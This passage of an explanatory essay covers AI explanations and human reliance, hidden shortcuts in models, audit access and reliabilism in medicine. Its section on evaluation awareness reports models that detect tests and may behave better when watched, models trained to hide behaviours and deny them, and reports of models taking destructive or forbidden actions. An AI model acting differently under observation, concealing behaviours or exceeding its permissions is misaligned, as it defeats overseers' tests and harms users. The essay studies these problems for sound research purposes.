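On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time by themselves, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the AI's answer. In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But explanations didn't significantly improve on showing the confidence figure in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

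The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its answer explained did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes without help and so learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried to make explanations less one-sided by showing the case for the AI's second choice as well when it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but weren't significantly more accurate overall. Perhaps they became suspicious without knowing what the right answer was. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's highlights in this two-sided form called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. A satisfaction survey would therefore have overstated how much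 the explanations helped.

A more recent experiment used prose explanations from a modern language model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people photographs, specifications and asking prices from German used-car listings. Each person judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right about 12 of them. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

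| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first change is statistically significant. Since the advice was right three times out of four, overall accuracy rose from about $0.75\times 69.9+0.25\times 40.0=62.4\%$ to $0.75\times 74.6+0.25\times 37.7=65.4\%$. The researchers measured reliance by counting correct final decisions, so by their measure it improved. But explanations made people agree with the AI more often, and the researchers found no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

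The arithmetic of agreeing more often is simple when there are only two possible answers. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people follow it $d$ percentage points more often whether it is right or not, their accuracy changes by

$$ad-(1-a)d = (2a-1)d$$

With $a=0.75$ and $d=4$, they gain 2 points. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, they would lose 0.8 points with the same explanations. A company that tested its explanations only with an accurate model could easily conclude that they help people judge advice, and then use them with a less accurate model.

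Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). But the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. People seem to have treated two conclusions from one model as independent confirmation. When the conclusions conflicted, showing the conflict made no difference.

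Each participant saw only four cases of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on how well people caught mistakes. Accepting all the advice would have given a score of 75%, but even the group that saw both explanations and separate conclusions averaged 66.9%.

Fok and Weld would say that such a person relied on the AI appropriately, even in the four cases where it was wrong. They would ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what she knew. They object to the usual definition, which makes reliance appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI recommends approving both, and one borrower later defaults. On the usual definition, the loan officer was right to follow the advice once and wrong to follow it the other time, though she had no way to tell the two applications apart. Fok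 and Weld's test is fairer to the user. Under their test, an explanation can improve reliance only by telling her something about the case or the AI that changes the AI's odds of being right relative to her own, or by persuading her to act on odds she already knew.

Explanations by example don't seem to help people judge when to rely on a model's advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared attributions, examples of similar cases, and a combination of the two in a study with 274 participants. None of the three improved reliance compared with advice without an explanation. Participants relied more on wrong advice when the explanation contained examples, even though such explanations appeared to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

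### The average over many experiments

Because the result of a single experiment can be misleading, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

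On average, people with an AI did better on the researchers' measure than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g=-0.23$). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g=0.46$), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with Cabrera's experiment on descriptions of an AI's weak spots. On hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They think this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

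Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to both and more to who does which part of the task. The advice about dividing up the work is sensible, but the finding on explanations averages over highlighted words, lists of weights and written arguments. If some of these help while others mislead, the average effect could be near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to tell whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than with others.

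In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies, all on generative AI such as chatbots. The analysis covered 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. As before, people with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g=-0.35$). But this time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone.

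There are good reasons to doubt that this overturns the earlier result. The analysis compares different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and the researchers looked at many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work. Most importantly, the paper reports an association between explanations and gains over people alone, not gains over whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. We would expect this association if explanations merely persuaded people to accept advice from an AI that is usually better than they are. The car experiment found the same thing on a small scale.

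### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. In their view, so many explanations disappoint because they do little to help people verify answers.

The main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether to accept an AI's answer that there is a way through. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. If it does, she has to solve the maze herself, since there may still be another path, but she has lost little time to the AI's mistake. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking a proposed one is quick.

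An AI that people can check in this way can help them even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10%, but whose explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise decides for herself, which gives her an accuracy of $0.1+0.9\times0.8=82\%$. This is only 2 points better than working alone, but if she had accepted all the AI's answers, her accuracy would have been 10%.

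Most explanations in experiments don't let people check the answer the way the path through the maze does. Highlighting the cheerful opening of a film review may show why a program called the review positive, but the writer could still condemn the film in the last line. Highlighted text can settle a question when it contains the answer, as with a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace as Ulm.

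Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these results but not in the other 24. In each of the five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, including two from Bansal and colleagues, and in each of those three, people working with the AI did as well without the explanations.

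Under the theory, an explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness. The schoolbook method Claude gave for 36 + 59 wasn't how it had found the answer, but anyone can use it to check that the answer is 95. The weights of the apartment model were perfectly faithful, but people couldn't learn from them what an apartment was worth. A notice that the apartment was unusual did help people, and it described the apartment rather than the model.

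The car experiment fits too. A buyer could check a remark about a scratched door against the photographs, but she couldn't tell from the remark whether the price was reasonable. Mishra and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for their results, pointing out that the explanations gave people no further evidence about the car. Recent sale prices of similar cars would have been such evidence. The study by Casolin and colleagues also showed people similar cases, but with the model's conclusions about them, which could show that the model was consistent but not whether it was right.

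The law school results are harder to explain with the theory, because written arguments didn't help even though a logical argument seems like something a reader could check. Fok and Weld classify these arguments as explanations that don't allow verification. They may be right, since the arguments were at most two sentences long and the researchers also wrote a persuasive one for each wrong option. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and they accept that verification is a matter of degree that depends on the task and the person. This makes it too easy to decide that any explanation that failed must have been hard to verify. A fairer test would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each explanation, then see whether this predicts how much the explanation improves their decisions.

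Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance paid more. This suggests why a radiologist with 60 films to read before lunch might ignore an explanation that could have helped her catch a mistake.

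Explanations might also teach people something they can use in later cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* suggests that explanations could draw attention to the relevant details of a task, and that people could learn from feedback when to rely on the AI. This is plausible for someone who uses the same system for years. The experiments offer little support so far. The people judging reviews learned after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve on confidence figures. But they judged only 50 reviews in 13 minutes, which is little time to learn.

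For some decisions, no explanation could let the user verify the answer. A judge can't check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, because the outcome is still in the future and two prisoners with identical records may behave differently. A loan officer can't check a prediction that an applicant will default, for the same reasons. At most, they can check the facts that went into the prediction. They have to judge the prediction itself by how often the system has been right about similar people.

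A radiologist's situation is somewhere between the maze solver's and the judge's. If the software outlines a patch at the base of the right lung, which she may have missed the first time, she can look there and decide whether it is pneumonia, a shadow or an old scar. Checking the outline requires being able to read X-rays, so a patient couldn't do it. If the software highlights the metal letter instead, she knows that its reason is bad, but the patient may have pneumonia anyway, so she has to read the film as if she had no software. Fok and Weld limit their theory to people deciding individual cases, as she is. A developer who finds the letter highlighted on film after film can act on the explanation by retraining the network.

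## What can tests of behaviour miss that a look inside might find?

A developer who sees the metal letter highlighted on film after film learns something that the X-ray network's error rate didn't show. The network would have passed if all the test films came from the hospital that uses the letters. An explanation of competence can be no more reliable than the tests behind it, which is a problem for critics who suspect that a system is right for bad reasons or that it will behave differently once the tests are over.

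### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a group of researchers tried to use machine learning to decide which pneumonia patients should go into hospital and which could safely stay at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why the most accurate model, a neural network, never got as far as a clinical trial. On one set of records it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted facts about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a random patient who died had a higher risk score than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

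Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including the pattern Lipton mentions, that patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. A model that had learned this pattern might advise sending them home.

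Testing the model on patients kept out of training wouldn't have revealed the danger, because those with asthma had also gone to intensive care. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated on the test patients, with a Brier score of

$$0.05\times0.95^2+0.95\times0.05^2=0.0475$$

A model that predicts 25%, the figure the hospital needs, scores worse, at 0.0875. A developer who chose between them by test score would pick the dangerous one. The test measures how many patients die after the care they actually had, but the hospital wants to know how many would die without it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care.

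The researchers knew several ways to correct the network's treatment of asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They abandoned the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might advise sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

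A test of behaviour could have caught the asthma problem by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in a patient's record and checking whether the network's score fell. But someone has to think of that test, or else try every fact and combination of facts. The records in the 2015 paper have 46 facts per patient, which makes 1,035 pairs, before counting larger combinations. The main advantage of a readable model here is that it shows people patterns they hadn't thought to test for.

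For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model of the form

$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a graph of how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the score, each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of facts, and $g$ is a fixed function that puts the risk on a scale where the contributions add up. The model had 56 of these graphs and heat maps. On 4,352 test patients its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate. It learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone looking at the asthma graph could see the pattern and delete it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the score, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

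The graph doesn't show that intensive care was the reason. The doctors knew that from their work. Someone who didn't know this might have decided that asthma drugs protect the lungs, and left the graph unchanged.

### When the hospital changes

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut looks accurate until it is used on different data. One network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. That shortcut might work well at a hospital that uses one of its scanners mostly for emergencies, but fail at a hospital with only one scanner.

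The pneumonia records contain subtler examples. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital's laboratory stopped running the test at night, very sick patients who arrived then would have no result either, and the model would predict a lower risk for them too.

The heart-rate graph had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to check the data. They found that 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant it was normal or hadn't been measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no patient data supported that part of the graph. A hospital with monitors that recorded every pulse would routinely send the model values in that range, such as 75. The test patients came from the same records and had the same gap, so the model's score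 on them doesn't show how accurate it would be on such values.

A hospital can protect itself against all this by testing the model on its own patients before relying on it, and again after anything changes. Testing is easier than reverse-engineering a network, and nobody has to guess the cause. But people don't always realise that a change matters to the software. Someone who had seen the urea graph would know to worry about a change in the laboratory's hours.

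### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike the X-ray network, a language model might behave better when someone is testing it, since a test often looks different from real work. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart *evaluation awareness*. Claude 3 Opus showed an early sign of it in 2024. When asked to find a sentence in a long text, it remarked that someone might have put the sentence there as a joke or to see if it was paying attention.

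*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real work when asked. It used 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, such as chatting with users or writing code. Each model read a record and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where it came from. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, here the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest did best.

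These results fit earlier ones. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on records of models using tools to carry out tasks. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at telling tests from real use, following a power law. But the exact figures depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real records was due to which model wrote them. Every model that judged the records rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

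A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not act differently if it does. But even imperfect recognition could bias the results. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model deletes files without permission in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests, and that it classifies each kind correctly 80% of the time. Testers would see the behaviour in $0.2\times5=1\%$ of tests, and users would see it in $0.8\times5=4\%$ of real tasks. If the model always classified tasks correctly, testers would never see the behaviour.

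OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. Two models continued each task from the same point. The system that checked for misbehaviour flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test more often.

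OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task on which either model had voiced a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring only if models usually state their suspicions. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that the model doesn't always do so. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, partly for this reason.

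Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI had a model compare simulated continuations with the originals and pick out the real one. The model chose Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that when that model voiced more suspicion than recent ones, Anthropic tried it out in internal pilot use and in test environments that the company believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

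OpenAI also warns that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable. In one security exercise, Sol attacked a forbidden but tempting target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. If a model fails none of $n$ independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate $p$ is below the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$, or 1% after 300 tests. The calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests, and a model that recognises a test breaks that assumption however large $n$ is.

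### Reading suspicion from the inside

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is in a test may itself give the model the idea. Researchers can avoid this by using a linear probe to read the model's internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

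A probe can mislead too. Test prompts may be tidier than real ones, and a probe that detected only tidiness would separate them just as well as one that detected the model's suspicion of being tested. Even if the probe does detect suspicion, the suspicion might not affect the model's behaviour. Researchers can check by suppressing the internal pattern and running the test again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes such experiments, using tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which changing these patterns altered behaviour relevant to safety.

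Suppressing the pattern may stop the model from recognising a test, which no test of behaviour can do. But it is hard to know what else this changes. If the model behaves worse afterwards, the reason may be that it no longer detects the test, or that it has lost some general caution that it also uses in real work.

Internal measurements can also help show whether a model misunderstood its permissions or ignored them. A deleted file looks the same in either case, but a developer would need to fix the two problems differently. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive while taking them. Such evidence is useful provided that researchers have labelled the internal patterns correctly.

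### Can inspectors find what somebody has planted?

Researchers can test whether inspection works by planting a defect and seeing if people find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with image networks, including some that estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. They added a hospital tag to all the training X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background.

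To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to films without one and measured how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They classed networks that changed their answer more than 85% of the time as defective, and those that did so less than 10% of the time as sound. Someone who already suspects a particular shortcut can check for it directly with a test of behaviour like this one, and may not need an explanation.

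Adebayo and colleagues then tried three kinds of explanation: highlighted pixels, scores for how much the network relied on concepts chosen by a person, and lists of the most influential training images. On a tagged film, highlighting generally picked out the tag for a defective network, but it also tended to do so for a sound network that didn't use the tag. When the inspectors' films had no tags, the explanations for the defective network showed no clear sign of the defect. All the methods did poorly with the blur.

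They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend networks that identified dog breeds. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Sound network, warned of possible shortcuts | Defective network, warned of possible shortcuts |
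|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As Adebayo and colleagues conclude, no explanation led unwarned people to reject a defective network, but two of the three methods did make them less keen on it than on a sound one. A reviewer whose rating drops from 4 to 3 might at least ask for more tests. The setting without tagged films was also harder than many real ones, because a hospital that clips letters to films will have plenty of tagged films to inspect.

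Later results are mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure the same thing and concluded that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that looks for sounds that recur across explanations. The researchers planted five accidental correlations, and the networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The method described three of the four clearly, described the other (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Combining many explanations probably helps, since a tag that appears on fifty films is less likely to be a coincidence than a tag that appears on one, but four shortcuts are too few to establish how often the method would work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting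 such correlations a significant challenge for current methods, and says that sparse autoencoders often fail on data unlike their training data.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and not to admit them. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, questioned each one and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. When a second model also wrote many varied prompts for the investigator, the figure rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the kind of prompt. Some of the investigator's tools came from an earlier auditing project by Marks and colleagues (2025).

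Tools for examining a model's internals did less well. They raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents about the behaviour, but made almost no difference on a comparable group trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit anywhere. Changing a model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

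These results suggest that access to internals is not enough to find a hidden behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the tools can't find it. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence and failed to use it, so a better investigator might do better with the same tools. Several of the tools also read the models' activity on only 50 general prompts. If a model favours one country only when asked about a trade dispute, its activity on a general prompt may show no trace of that.

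Inspecting a neural network usually means watching it respond to inputs, so an inspector needs the right inputs just as a tester does. Like testing, tracing a circuit on films without tags probably wouldn't reveal a tag detector. The readable pneumonia model was different, because inspectors could see its asthma graph before entering any patient's data.

### How much should an auditor be allowed to see?

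Most outside audits of leading AI systems up to early 2024 relied only on asking the system questions and examining its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more access than this, and they distinguish several kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | How she might use it on the X-ray software (invented) |
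|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She can submit inputs and see outputs | Run films from five other hospitals |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the activity of certain neurons | Check whether that activity differs between bedside films and others |
| White-box | Everything inside, including the parameters and the ability to retrain | Calculate which small changes to a film would raise its score most |
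| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Find out which patients' films have a metal letter |

One argument is that asking a system questions can't prove it has no faults, because it has too many possible inputs to test. A developer that knows an auditor's questions in advance could also adjust the answers without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how to change an input to cause a failure, which is usually much more efficient than trial and error. She can also retrain the system slightly to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

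They also claim that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might answer conservative and liberal users differently. If no probe could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was talking to, that would be strong evidence that it didn't treat them differently. The reasoning is sound, but a capable language model probably does represent a user's politics, if only to understand what the user means. The auditor would then still need to find out whether the model uses that information, and comparing its answers may be the easiest way to do so.

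*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Such access works for any kind of system and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This holds for the X-ray software if the auditor uses realistic films, but not for a language model that can recognise an audit. The measurements of 2025 and 2026 make this exception harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

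Developers object to giving auditors more access mainly because a leaked model could help criminals and leaked methods could help competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest three types of protection. An auditor could run her analysis remotely on the developer's computers and get back the results without being able to copy the model's parameters. She could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Or the law could require confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors.

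None of these is complete. Some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so someone has to decide which requests to allow, and Casper and colleagues admit that designing a secure and flexible system is an unsolved problem. On trade secrets, they make the good point that developers already take a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. An auditor barred from working for a competitor might be less of a risk.

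Some of the outside-the-box information would not help anyone copy a model, so the objections also apply less to it than to the parameters. One example is that hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care, which explained the asthma rule. Another is the metal letters, which the auditor of the X-ray software could learn about by asking a radiographer.

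## Is proven reliability enough to justify trust?

A hospital could test its X-ray software on thousands of its own patients, check every result against the final diagnosis, and still not know how the software works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that, in medicine, a good enough test record can justify using such a system. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this view *reliabilism* and credits London with first applying it to machine learning in clinics.

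### London's argument

London starts from the expectation that experts can say why their recommendations are right. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a certain thickness of steel, because engineers understand loads and materials well. London thinks it is a mistake to expect the same of medicine.

Treatments often work before anyone knows why. When London wrote, psychiatrists had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, but its mechanism was still uncertain. If doctors may prescribe lithium because experience and trials show that it helps, then not knowing how a program works can't be enough reason to reject it.

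Theories about why a treatment should work have also often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop lung cancer and to die than those who didn't, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

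Doctors' judgments are opaque too. The patient in the clinic often differs from the patients in the trials, so the doctor adjusts for age or other illnesses. She may not be able to explain how she does this, and an equally qualified colleague might do it differently.

Finally, less accurate tools harm patients. Suppose, for illustration, that an opaque program detects 94% of pneumonias and a readable one detects 90%. For every 1,000 patients with pneumonia, a hospital that insists on the readable program would miss 40 more cases than one that uses the opaque program.

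London concludes that regulators should approve a program for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied settings, compare it with usual care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep auditing it afterwards, rather than just advertise its accuracy.

The lithium example shows that people can be justified in using something they don't understand. The history of false theories shows less, since it gives good reason not to accept an explanation in place of a test, but few critics of black boxes propose doing so. Rudin, for instance, wants readable models that have been tested as strictly as opaque ones. Having a theory did no harm in itself, but the surgeons were wrong to act on it for so long without testing it.

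The 40 missed pneumonias depend on a gap in accuracy between opaque and interpretable models, and Rudin says that gap usually does not exist for data in tables. London's argument therefore matters most for images, but even there, opaque models and very simple ones may not be the only options. Grote describes a 2021 network by Barnett and colleagues that examines mammograms and has some of radiologists' case-based reasoning built into it. He thinks such mixed designs suit medicine better than very simple models do.

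### Would a trial have caught the asthma rule?

People who want readable models often cite the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, but London argues that it correctly predicted deaths under usual care. The mistake, in his view, would have been to use it to decide who could safely stay at home. He adds that being able to read a model can encourage this kind of mistake, because people take an association they understand for a cause. In one model, a negative cocaine test in a patient's record predicted a return to hospital, but a doctor who knows this still doesn't know what to do about it.

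London's remedy is to test a model on the decision it will be used for. For the pneumonia model, this means a trial in which it really does send some patients home. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive usual care and the model decides for another 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Patients in each group | Deaths under usual care | Deaths when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | 5 | 25 |
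| Without asthma | 900 | 90 | 63 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 88 |

The trial favours the model, although using the model led to 20 more deaths among asthma patients. Separate results for asthma patients would show this, but only if somebody thought to ask for them. A doctor who had read the model's asthma graph would have known of the danger before anyone died. So even someone who agrees with London that the trial should decide has a reason to inspect the model first.

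### What counts as evidence of reliability?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when a doctor is justified in believing an opaque program's output. Their answer is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek had developed earlier for computer simulations. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four indicators would show that it is reliable.

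| Indicator | What it asks | Possible evidence for dose-AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Do the results agree with known solutions and with experiments? | It reproduces doses that specialists have worked out by hand, and patients respond to them as predicted |
| Robustness analysis | Do the results reflect the core of the model, or an accident of how somebody built it? | Rounding a patient's weight to the nearest kilogram barely changes the dose |
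| History of implementations | How have this system and the methods behind it fared before? | Two hospitals have used it for three years, and a third gave it up |
| Expert knowledge | Do specialists endorse the system and its results? | Cancer doctors review a sample of its doses every month |

Durán and Jongsma emphasize expert knowledge most, partly because reliability varies from place to place. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a program whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

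Grote objects that the indicators are too vague to apply, because nobody has said how much robustness is enough or how accurate a medical system must be. The formal definition doesn't help, because it requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. A new program that is right 60% of the time could pass if the old one was right 55% of the time.

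### Explanations that reassure without informing

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box only moves the opacity somewhere else. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the X-ray network. The radiologist now needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque to her as the network.

This is a good warning about post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a readable model, which needs no second program to explain it. It is also an odd argument for reliabilists to make, because if people can trust an opaque diagnostic program that has passed the right tests, they can trust an opaque explanation program for the same reason.

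The better objection is that explanation programs often fail such tests. Grote describes a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for trained networks with heatmaps for networks whose parameters were still random. The heatmaps were often very similar, so they can't have shown what the trained networks had learned. A later study found the same problem with medical images. Heatmaps can expose an obvious shortcut, such as the metal letter, but a doctor who feels reassured by a sensible-looking heatmap may have learned nothing about the network.

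Babic and colleagues made a similar complaint about medical systems in 2021. As Grote reports, they think healthcare professionals should be wary of post-hoc explanations and pay attention to whether a system is safe and effective. This resembles London's view, but they also repeat Rudin's case for readable models and argue that a program for deciding which patients to treat first can be fair only if it uses clinically meaningful facts. These positions are compatible, since a hospital can demand good trial results from every system and still prefer the readable one when two perform equally well.

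### From a justified belief to a justified action

Durán and Jongsma concede that a program's reliability doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Their example is a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it reports a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could defend their choice as putting safety first.

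A little arithmetic shows why even a perfectly calibrated prediction can't settle this. Let $p$ be the chance of infection, $b$ the harm of waiting if the baby is infected, and $c$ the harm of giving antibiotics to a baby who isn't. Treating at once does less harm on average if

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

A doctor who considers waiting ten times as harmful as needless antibiotics should treat any baby whose risk is above 9%. If she weighs the two harms 10 to 3 instead, the threshold is 23%. At a risk of 20%, she would treat the baby by the first threshold but wait by the second, and no improvement in the program would remove that disagreement.

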